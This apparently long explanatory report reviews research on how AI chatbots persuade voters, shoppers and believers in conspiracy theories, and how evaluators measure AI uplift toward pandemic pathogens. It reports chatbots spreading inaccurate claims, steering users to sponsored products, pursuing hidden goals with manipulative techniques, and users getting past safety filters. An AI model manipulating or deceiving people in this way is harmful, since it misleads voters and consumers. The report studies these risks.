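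According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the American part had 2,306 participants, who knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. About two months before the 2024 presidential election, they exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of television-style advertisements that researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters, but accounts disagree about its size. Waldron gives 1.51 points, while one of the researchers told Science in Poland that it was 2.3.

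The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before the 2025 national elections, chatbots moved opponents of a candidate by about 10 points, a shift Rand called "shockingly large". A Massachusetts test on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced a double-digit shift.

The most likely explanation is that most Americans already had firm opinions of Trump and Harris, while few had thought much about psychedelics. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research supporting this, in which voters changed their views more when they learned about less familiar candidates. If that's right, chatbots are a bigger concern in local races, referendums and party primaries than in presidential elections, which get more attention.

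Rand told AFP that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, changed how they said they would vote, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). The American figure covers only people who had talked with a chatbot, not the whole electorate, and Rand cautioned that intentions aren't votes.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that roughly a third of the American effect remained after a month. They also point out that in all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every model to stick to the facts. A company could therefore give its chatbots the same instructions for both sides and still misinform one side's audience more.

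### Against advertisements and human persuaders

Comparing chatbots with advertisements from older studies is risky because the participants and settings differ. Chen, Kalla and Le tried to avoid this problem in two experiments in 2025, in which they tested seven models on two American issues with a total of 19,145 participants.

Talking with a chatbot increased by 20.3 percentage points the share of people who thought illegal immigrants should qualify for lower in-state college fees. A video of an advocate increased it by 13.5 points. Chatbots changed 13.6% of people's minds about the minimum wage, compared with an estimated 5.9% for a campaign advertisement. This second comparison is weaker because participants saw a blank page instead of the video, due to a technical fault, and the researchers had to adapt a figure from an earlier study.

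That earlier study, by the same three researchers and others, had used an older Claude model and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. The researchers attribute the change in results to better models. This is plausible, but the comparison gives the chatbots an advantage, because the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbot in a typical conversation wrote 614 words, which take a few minutes to read. Someone who agrees to a few minutes of argument has already given a campaign far more attention than most people give an advertisement. The researchers also measured opinions only immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the chatbots' lead would have lasted.

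Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments, and xAI's Grok was the least. In the first experiment, every chatbot carried out its persuasive task in every conversation. Developers don't train their models to refuse ordinary political advocacy, so the kind of safeguards that matter for pathogens have almost no effect here.

Comparing AI with a person who can reply is fairer than comparing it with a video. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants gave their view on one of ten British policy questions, then discussed it in a live text conversation with either an AI or a human. The human persuaders ranged from 132 ordinary online workers to elite debaters. The researchers offered the best of them large cash rewards and time to prepare, and coached some of the debaters with feedback on how persuasive they had been. The AI was more persuasive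 than both the experts and the average worker.

The text-only format favors AI, though. Hackenburg and colleagues had predicted that models might beat elite human persuaders because models can produce a lot of information almost instantly. A debater on a doorstep or a stage also has a voice, a face and perhaps a reputation, which played no part in this text-based contest. The result shows that AI can replace the people who answer a campaign's messages, but not that it can replace the candidate.

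### Conspiracy theories, in both directions

Chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories are the clearest case of persuasion that helps people. Waldron describes a study by Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues in which AI arguments reduced these beliefs even when participants thought they were talking with a human expert. Participants seem to have been persuaded by the arguments rather than by any special trust in machines.

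*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that a chatbot arguing for a conspiracy theory, rather than against one, raised belief in it by 13.6 points. In exploratory analyses, belief also rose in theories that the conversation hadn't mentioned, just as debunking lowered belief in other theories.

The chatbot persuaded many people that a conspiracy theory might have something to it but, encouragingly, it was better at getting people to abandon one altogether. When it debunked a theory, 16% of participants shifted by 40 points or more, compared with only 7% when it argued for the theory.

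Experiments that plant a false belief can hardly measure how long it would have lasted, because researchers have a duty to correct it. In one published conversation about the false claim that aircraft trails poison the air, a corrective explanation undid the change in belief, but no one would be on hand to give that explanation outside an experiment.

### What people buy, and a developer's test

Some of the largest effects come from shopping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose products, some of which were sponsored. With an ordinary search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored product. That share did not change significantly when a chatbot replaced the page and only listed sponsored products first, but it rose to 61.2% when the chatbot actively promoted them.

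Warning people didn't help much, as more than half still chose a sponsored product after learning that the chatbot would promote some. A rule requiring chatbots to disclose their sponsorship would therefore leave most of the effect in place. Telling the chatbot to hide its intentions made it less effective, with 40.7% of people choosing a sponsored product, perhaps because it couldn't promote products as strongly while being subtle.

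These results show that a chatbot can steer a choice in a conversation that the user began for some other purpose. The numbers don't apply to politics, though, because changing one's party can mean breaking with friends and family, whereas someone with no strong preference between two similar products gives up little by taking the recommended one.

Developers have published few tests of manipulation on real people. In the most substantial, which Google DeepMind ran in three countries, Akbulut and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro. They told the model to use manipulative techniques in one condition, and in another they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. Participants had at least five exchanges with the model, then faced decisions with real consequences, including one that involved money.

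The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the researchers measured the changes in the same session, so they could not tell whether the effects lasted. They also kept any harm to participants small, since it would be unethical to talk volunteers into a ruinous investment. Every ethical test of manipulation has this limit, so none can measure the severe harm that a safety policy is supposed to prevent.

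### Evidence from outside experiments

In December 2025, the AI Security Institute wrote that there was "currently little evidence" of people using conversational AI for malicious persuasion at scale. This deserves some weight because the institute is a government body that looks for such dangers and co-ran the largest study of them. But covert persuasion in private conversations would be hard to detect, because only a chatbot's operator can read all its conversations. A network of fake social media accounts, by contrast, leaves public posts that outsiders can find and count.

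Chen, Kalla and others found that few people respond when a campaign has to advertise its chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla instead tested a useful chatbot that brought up politics unprompted. After eight weeks, it had little effect on its users' political views. That experiment came closest to the situation people fear most, a popular assistant with a hidden agenda, so its result should count for more than another large effect from a survey with paid participants.

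Researchers can't detect such effects in the results of the US midterm elections of November 2026, because ballots are secret, many things move votes at once, and both parties can use chatbots. Opinion polls wouldn't help much either. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could easily miss a shift of a quarter of a point, though a shift that small could decide a close seat. To measure the effects, researchers would need either the chatbot companies' records or an experiment during the campaign, like the one Lin and colleagues ran in 2024.

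### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can accept the experimental finding that a conversation shifts opinions by 10 points and still doubt that it will matter, because so few people will have the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues largely agree, and call this perhaps the most important limit on their findings. The long, information-heavy exchanges that persuade best are also the ones people are least likely to seek out. Rand makes the same point.

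People may like talking politics with a chatbot more than sceptics expect. Participants in the British study could collect their full fee after two exchanges, yet they stayed for seven on average. This is weak evidence, since they had signed up for a paid survey and had already set aside the time. A better reply to the sceptics is that a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can raise politics during some other conversation, as the shopping chatbot raised its sponsors' products, so it doesn't have to attract anyone to a political discussion. The eight-week experiment is the obvious test of that reply, and so far its results favour the sceptics.

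Vargiu and Nai point out that real campaigns contain many conflicting messages and that voters can ignore any of them, whereas a participant in an experiment hears one side without interruption. The effects of rival chatbots might largely cancel out, but less so if one company's assistant dominated the market and favored one side, because no opponent would reach as many people.

Distrust may also protect people from persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct mistaken beliefs about economics in three rounds of conversation. It was less persuasive when participants had reason to think it politically biased. An openly partisan chatbot would presumably face the same resistance, which gives a dishonest operator a motive to make its chatbot look neutral. Public warnings about bias would also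 make it harder for chatbots to talk people out of false beliefs.

The argument that the effects fade is weaker than it seems. If a third of the 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters remained after a month, that would be about 1.3 points. The advertisements Waldron mentions had about a quarter of the chatbot's effect, or roughly 1 point, right after people saw them. So the chatbot's effect after a month may have been about as large as an advertisement's immediate effect. Campaigns spend heavily on advertisements despite this small effect, and they can save their best efforts for the last weeks before a vote.

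The durability of the effect is also some evidence that participants were not only being polite. People who know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may report a change of mind because they think the researchers want one, but they have little reason to keep reporting it when asked again a month later without a chatbot. Politeness could still explain some of the part of the effect that disappeared.

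There may also be a limit to how far anyone can be persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories of communication that hold that people are naturally wary of persuasion, in which case successive improvements in models would add less and less persuasive power. The experiments don't settle whether such a limit exists. The most advanced models they tested date from 2025, and companies have released several generations since.

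Current evidence supports the sceptics about a campaign that has to find its own audience, because it would pay a lot for each conversation and lose more than half the effect within a month. Their case is less certain for a company that already has the audience, because it rests mainly on a single eight-week experiment.

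## What pandemic-pathogen uplift means and how it is measured

A model could contribute to a pandemic by helping just one person, whereas persuasion is dangerous mainly when a model reaches a huge audience. Testers therefore want to know how much a model improves a person's chances of success. They measure this uplift as the difference in results between two groups of similar people, one with a model and one with the internet alone. They compare groups because the same person can't attempt an unfamiliar task for the first time both with and without a model.

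### Doubling a small number

Suppose 1% of people complete a task with the internet alone, and 2% do so when they also have a model. The model has doubled the success rate but added only one success for every 100 people who try. A rise from 50% to 51% adds just as many successes but raises the rate by only a fiftieth. The same result can sound alarming as a doubling or trivial as one percentage point, so readers need the starting rate as well as the change.

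One extra success could be catastrophic if it led to a pandemic, but trials are bad at detecting such a small increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2% by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group. The best-known laboratory trial, which the research group Active Site ran in 2025, had 153 people in total. Researchers can choose easier tasks that more people can complete, but then they have to guess how the results apply to harder ones.

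A threshold set as a multiple can also come out above 100%. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it set its threshold for significant added risk at five times an internet-only score of 25%. Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that this would be 125%. The threshold makes sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores.

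The comparison also goes wrong if people in the internet-only group secretly use a model, one of the problems that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns about. Suppose the true success rates are 10% without a model and 25% with one. If a fifth of the internet-only group cheats, that group's rate rises to 13%, and the measured uplift falls from 15 percentage points to 12.

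Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, counts any improvement in human performance as uplift, while the UK's AI Security Institute focuses on help for people trying to do harm. OpenAI has used the term for the improvement from one version of a model to the next, which involves no human users.

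### Biology exams, useful research, chemicals and design software

High exam scores alone are weak evidence of uplift. It would be more worrying if a model could help users work out why an experiment had failed and so get past a step that would otherwise have stopped them, according to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026). NTI is a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and it brings together testers from China, Europe and the United States to compare methods.

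A trial also can't separate dangerous help from useful help. The volunteers do harmless work, so a positive result shows that the model helps people do biology, which is what a university or a drug company wants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, looked for points in the exchange between user and model where controls might limit misuse without hindering ordinary research.

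Companies often put chemical and biological weapons in the same category, but a pandemic pathogen spreads from person to person, which a chemical can't do. A model's help with one is also poor evidence that it would help with the other. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios separately and got different results for each. Even a test labelled "biological" may not be about pandemics. The paper's biological category included toxins, which don't spread between people, and an attack scenario needed to aim for only 100 casualties.

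*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguished specialised biological design software from language models, which could give many more people access to existing knowledge. Design software learns from biological data, such as protein sequences, and Ho and Berg suggest that it might increase the severity of the worst attacks more than the frequency of attacks.

That distinction is becoming less clear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that an agent using such software may have abilities that testers would miss if they examined the agent and the software separately.

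### Whom a model might help

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to materials needed to make a dangerous pathogen. A model could increase that number or help people who already have the skills and access do more, and a test designed to detect one effect may miss the other.

Testers can count how many novices complete a task, but "novice" covers people with very different levels of training. Active Site's volunteers had at most two weeks of hands-on laboratory experience. Gupta and colleagues required volunteers for their biology tests to have passed at least one relevant college-level course, and excluded anyone who had finished a biology degree. A student near the end of a degree might gain much more from a model than a complete beginner. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*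 (2026) suggests this is because people with basic training can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

Counting successes doesn't work well for trained scientists, because many would complete a basic task without a model. A test has to measure how much time a model saves them, or whether it helps them work outside their own speciality. Scientists also differ greatly from one another. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that each expert do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, with half starting on each, so that every expert serves as their own comparison. It would be hard to find two tasks that are equally difficult but different enough that doing one doesn't teach people how to do the other.

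A well-funded team can hire much of the expertise that a novice lacks, so a model would matter most if it helped the team do something new. Evaluators have no established procedure against which to grade such work. In a February post published by METR, one of the researchers behind the Active Site trial adds that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices and that research this close to real misuse needs closer oversight.

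### The better warning sign

AI companies have largely settled on treating a model as dangerous once it can help non-experts, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The forum post argues that this threshold will warn companies too late. Experts know what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one, so they should benefit from a better model long before novices do. If companies wait until novices succeed in trials, experts may by then have had dangerous help for years.

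History gives the argument some support. People with graduate degrees led the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and a senior American biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 letter attacks in the United States. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, described five cases of people using Claude for worrying biological research, all involving scientists. These five cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because a company may be more likely to notice a scientist's detailed technical questions than a beginner's vague ones.

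One reader of the post replied that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to kill millions of people, 300 million Americans would include 300 such people, but 200,000 people with biology PhDs would include only 0.2. With these invented numbers, an expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice before experts as a group became the bigger danger. That is possible. If a novice's chance of success were 1 in 100,000, an expert's would need to be only 1.5%.

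The reader's argument is about where most of the danger lies, so it doesn't contradict the claim that experts benefit earlier. But expert uplift has its own weakness as a warning sign. Scientists use AI because it speeds up their work, so a warning triggered by any help to an expert would be triggered constantly. Testers would have to look for something narrower, such as a trained person completing a step that they couldn't complete without the model. People with some training but without long experience may be the best group to watch, because they far outnumber experts and should show the effects of a better model sooner than novices.

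### Skill that isn't written down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to put into words, such as the feel for when an experiment is going wrong. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that people who worry about AI and biological weapons badly underestimate its importance. She describes a Soviet weapons plant that had samples and extensive written instructions from the institute that designed the weapon, yet took five years to produce it. The plant's staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them.

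Some of this knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not know they have it. Some exists only in a team that has worked together, and some in the habits of an organisation. On this view, a chatbot's instructions add only more written material. A beginner also can't tell when the instructions are wrong.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term “tacit knowledge” groups together skills of very different difficulty. They work at SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biological tests for AI models. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. American universities alone awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, so basic competence is not rare.

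Neither side thinks a beginner can quickly acquire an expert's judgement, but they disagree about whether an attacker would need it. The Soviet case doesn't settle this, because a state plant producing a weapon in quantity faces problems that a smaller project might not. Jia and colleagues' evidence that many people learn basic skills doesn't settle it either, because those skills might not be enough.

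A model can score well on an exam and still be much less help to novices in the laboratory. Suppose a model can solve 90% of the practical problems in a trial when an expert asks the questions. If novices ask well enough to get those solutions 60% of the time, and carry them out properly half the time, they will solve only 27% of the problems. Novices often use models badly. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the novices who had a model never showed it a picture, although it could have looked at their work.

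Poor bench skill was only part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notes and conversations and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. Better models could fix this even if the novices' bench skills didn't improve.

### What each kind of test can show

| Type of test | What it can show | What it can't show |
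|---|---|---|
| Question sets | How much a model knows, and how it compares with other models and with experts | Whether people would ask the right questions, or could act on the answers |
| Graded written plans | Whether people plan better with a model than with the internet alone | Whether a plan would work |
| Supervised laboratory trials on harmless materials | Whether a model helps people complete practical work | Whether the help would carry over to dangerous work, other users or newer models |

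Ho and Berg calculated in 2025 that question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Low scores on these sets used to be reassuring, but models now outscore experts on most of them.

Gupta and colleagues, for example, had 527 volunteers write plans for fictional scenarios, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. Some volunteers had the model from the start, some never had it, and others planned without it and revised their work with it the next day. This design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one. The researchers called uplift "material" only if both comparisons were statistically significant and both gains were at least 10% of the scoring scale. A model that helped greatly with new plans but not with revisions would not have met this standard.

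Nobody carries out the plans, so the experts' estimates of success are informed guesses. Models also write fluently, which might lead markers to overrate a plan.

Laboratory trials avoid this problem because the work either succeeds or fails. They can still understate the danger, since volunteers paid by the hour for eight weeks may be less determined than a real attacker and have less time. They can also overstate it, because the organisers provide a laboratory and equipment that an attacker might struggle to get.

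Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million spent building one widely used question set. Time was a bigger obstacle than money, because four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while the volunteers were in the laboratory. The post on METR's site therefore proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. That would work for a model whose developer can tighten its safeguards after release, but not for an open-weight model.

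Active Site used models with their safety filters turned off, so its trial measured what the models could contribute, not what an ordinary customer would get. NTI writes that "None of these evaluations directly measure biological risk." The risk also depends on how many people would try and what other obstacles they would face.

### What outsiders can't check

Testers withhold details because a published question about a dangerous step, with its correct answer, could teach someone that step. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* calls this an information hazard. It also warns of attention hazards, in which publicity about a possible misuse gives people the idea. Governments and companies withhold other information too. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about malicious actors and the technical obstacles they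 face is confidential.

This leaves outsiders unable to check whether the tests behind an alarming claim were realistic, or whether the company's testers tried hard enough before it made a reassuring one.

Security doesn't explain all the omissions, though. Publishing the range of Anthropic's score would have helped readers understand the threshold, and it's hard to see how it could have helped an attacker. Ho and Berg found that companies often left out such harmless details, including how they had tried to get the best performance from a model.

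*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sensible compromise. Companies would publish everything that is safe to publish, including which results would have changed their conclusion. They would give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in their report. The public would still have to take some claims on trust, but would not be relying only on the company selling the model. The statement would provide little assurance if the body had only a few days to examine the evidence.

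## What uplift studies have found

AI models help people a great deal with written biology tasks. Novices with a model answer several times as many hard questions correctly as novices without one. Trained biologists also write better plans with a model, though graders have found serious faults in even the best plans. There is much less evidence from laboratories. The one large trial, which tested models from mid-2025, found no clear difference between novices with and without a model in how many finished the practical work.

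### The null results of 2024

The first two sizeable trials, both published in early 2024, found no statistically significant effect. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, 36 people, from novices to experts, planned a fictional attack using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two AI models. Plans written with one model scored slightly worse than the internet-only plans, and those written with the other scored slightly better. The participants used the public versions of the models, which often refused to help, so the trial measured the models and their safeguards together.

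OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* tested a research version of GPT-4, which refused less often, with 50 people who had doctorates in biology and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was large enough to rule out chance.

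Still, all four differences in OpenAI's trial favoured the participants with access to the model, and the experts gained more than the students, perhaps because trained people ask better questions. But GPT-4 is now more than three years old, so neither trial has much bearing on current models.

### Exams that models now pass easily

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped to build, covers practical problems that virologists face in the laboratory. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it, even though they answered questions in their own specialities. According to Anthropic, Claude went from below expert level to well above it within a year.

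Scores have kept rising. On a version of the test that includes images, Anthropic reported 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives about 61% for the model that OpenAI released in November, compared with 21.6% for experts. SecureBio got that score with OpenAI's biology filters turned off and left out any questions the model refused.

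Strict marking helps explain the experts' low score of 21.6%. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every true one and no false ones. If a question has five statements and an expert judges each correctly 74% of the time, the expert will get the whole question right only about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). A model that judges each statement correctly 91% of the time will get the whole question right about 62% of the time. So a model can score almost three times as high as the experts while being right about individual statements only about a quarter more often.

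SecureBio found no large jump in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities. The model scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test but did worse on some other tests.

### Novices in the laboratory

The Active Site trial tested whether novices could use a model's knowledge to do practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 153 novices, who took part from June to August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

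The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both groups had already taken a four-hour course in using AI. Each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone, had a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it, and could try as often as they liked.

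The trial had five tasks, all using low-risk materials. Before it began, the researchers registered their main measure, which was whether a participant completed all three "core" tasks. Staff who didn't know which group a participant was in judged the results.

| Task completed | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main measure) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| First core task | 69% | 55% |
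| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Preparatory task | 82% | 78% |
| Follow-up task | 10% | 7% |

On the main measure, the trial found no evidence that AI helped novices finish. Four people succeeded with AI and five without. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

The result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters who had made predictions. According to the post on METR's site, several lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat. The result also partly settled an older dispute about what beginners can do without AI, because five people with hardly any laboratory experience completed all three core tasks in eight weeks using little more than search engines and videos.

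#### Why nine successes can't settle the question

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, so the comparison between groups depends heavily on chance. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher completion rate, 7.8% to 6.6%.

But a small lead would not have been statistically significant. With five successes in the internet-only group, the AI group would have needed 13, more than two and a half times as many, to pass the trial's own statistical test at the usual 5% level. If AI doubled a novice's chances from 6.6% to 13.2%, the AI group would have about ten successes on average, so a trial of this size would usually miss the effect.

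Hong and colleagues likewise calculated that their study had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (from a 6.6% success rate to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%). For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate itself, they would have needed about 250 people in each group.

The test was weaker than the researchers had planned because success rates were far lower than they had expected. They had predicted that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that wide. Outside experts and forecasters had guessed 12% and 27%, which were also far too high.

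The trial makes a very large effect unlikely. The 95% interval for the AI group's success rate ran from 0.24 to 2.62 times the other group's, so AI might have halved or doubled a novice's chances, but it probably didn't quadruple them.

#### Signs of modest help

The individual tasks had more successes, so they are more informative. The AI group did better on four of the five. The clearest difference was on the first core task, where the P value was 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. AI users also finished that task about six days sooner, with fewer attempts. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of the AI group completed it, compared with 63% of the others, a statistically significant difference. This comparison is less reliable, however, because leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups differ in other ways.

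Whether AI appears to have helped depends on the measure. About 14 people in the AI group completed the third core task, compared with nine in the other group. But only four of those 14 also completed the other two core tasks, compared with five of the nine, so the main measure slightly favours the other group.

Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group got that far. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent comparisons would be, because the same people are counted at every step. A person who gets an early step right has a chance at the later ones, so a few strong participants can put their group ahead on many steps.

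The researchers pooled the five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gave an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the result justifies another trial but shouldn't be relied on as a finding. Still, it's fairer to conclude from the whole trial that AI probably helped modestly than that it didn't help.

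Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group lowered its estimate of how much the models were helping, while the internet-only group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

The trial also tested the skills separately rather than in a single project, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. Completing all three is therefore much easier than running a real project without help.

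The other published laboratory trial with novices, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory called *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had ten participants. Its results leaned towards AI being helpful but were not statistically significant. With five people in each group, even four successes against one would not have been significant. A pilot this small can help researchers plan a bigger trial, but it can hardly measure uplift.

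### Novices on paper

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Scale AI and SecureBio, came out in February 2026, the same month as the Active Site paper. It reported a much larger effect on written and computer-based work. Fifty-seven novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several leading models and compare the models' answers.

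The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

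Models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, models alone scored 60.5% and novices using models scored 42.2%. On another test, the scores were 49.2% for models alone and 25.3% for novices using them, so these participants would have done better, on average, by copying a good model's answer.

One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. Another possible explanation is that a few participants found the test's questions posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop using it early.

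On one long task, novices without AI scored slightly higher than those with it (58.2% against 53.4%). The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper on which the task was based, and they think a model might have saved the most effort in finding it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence either way.

Ten of the study's 57 participants, none with a scientific background, did all the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 usually did one programming task each. Alternating is a good way to allow for differences in ability, but ten people are a small sample for generalising about novices, however many questions they answer. Some participants also had experience in testing AI models, which a typical novice wouldn't have.

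AI made people more confident as well as more accurate. When participants said they were 100% sure of an answer, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%. The participants with AI therefore judged their own answers better, but were still wrong more often than not when they felt certain.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI access gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They inferred this from participants' written comments, which may not mention every refusal. The finding is a reason to doubt the safeguards of mid-2025, but it doesn't measure how often those safeguards worked.

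### Developers' trials with experts

Developers have mostly tested uplift by having small groups write plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one controlled trial by Anthropic and none by the six other developers it covered. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the results. The gains in that trial were part of the reason Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

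The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's published report on the model's tests and risks, describes a later trial with people who had doctorates in biology but no background in weapons or biodefence. Participants had 16 hours to write a detailed laboratory plan. Anthropic had the plans checked for 18 critical faults, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

Plans by the 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical faults, compared with 6.6 for the ten people who used the older Opus 4.6. The Mythos group earned about 64% of the available marks, significantly more than the 37% earned by a control group of six who had only the internet. Anthropic had decided to consider the result notable if the average fell below 1.8 faults. The Mythos group's average was well above that, and even the best plan had two critical faults.

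The comparison with the control group rests on only six people, and the comparison between models is even less reliable. An earlier group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 faults, fewer than the 6.6 averaged by the group using the newer Opus 4.6. But Anthropic had given the earlier group four days instead of three to complete its 16 hours of work, and with ten people in a group, chance could also explain the difference. The averages of 5.6, 6.6 and 4.3 are therefore weak evidence of a trend.

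Because a plan has to avoid all 18 faults, the average number of faults can hide rapid progress. Plans that average 4.3 faults avoid any given fault about 76% of the time. If the faults were independent, only 0.76¹⁸, or about 0.7%, of such plans would avoid all of them. At an average of 6.6 faults, the figure would be about 0.03%, and at Anthropic's mark of 1.8, it would be about 15%. Real faults aren't independent, since someone who misunderstands the work will make several mistakes at once. But the calculation shows how some plans could suddenly succeed after a series of trials in which every plan failed.

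Anthropic also had the model write five plans as an agent, without a biologist. These averaged 4.0 faults, about the same as the plans by biologists using the model, though there were too few plans to tell the two averages apart. As in Zhang and colleagues' study, the people seem to have added little to what the model could do alone, even though here they had doctorates.

In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write a different kind of plan. Graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They thought the results were similar to those for earlier models. Anthropic reported no control group for this trial, so the graders estimated the uplift rather than measuring it.

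More than a dozen specialists also questioned the model directly. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which meant it saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. The specialists praised its ability to pull together research from different fields, but found that it tended to suggest complicated approaches over simple ones and rarely challenged a bad idea. Several thought it helped users most in fields they knew little about, but one of them pointed out that this may be because people are worse at spotting its mistakes outside their own field.

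### Verdicts on the newest models

Anthropic and OpenAI each judge their models against a lower and a higher threshold. The lower one is about whether a model can help people with basic training make weapons that already exist. The higher one is about help with creating new and worse threats, which for Anthropic means helping an expert team cause far more damage than COVID-19 did.

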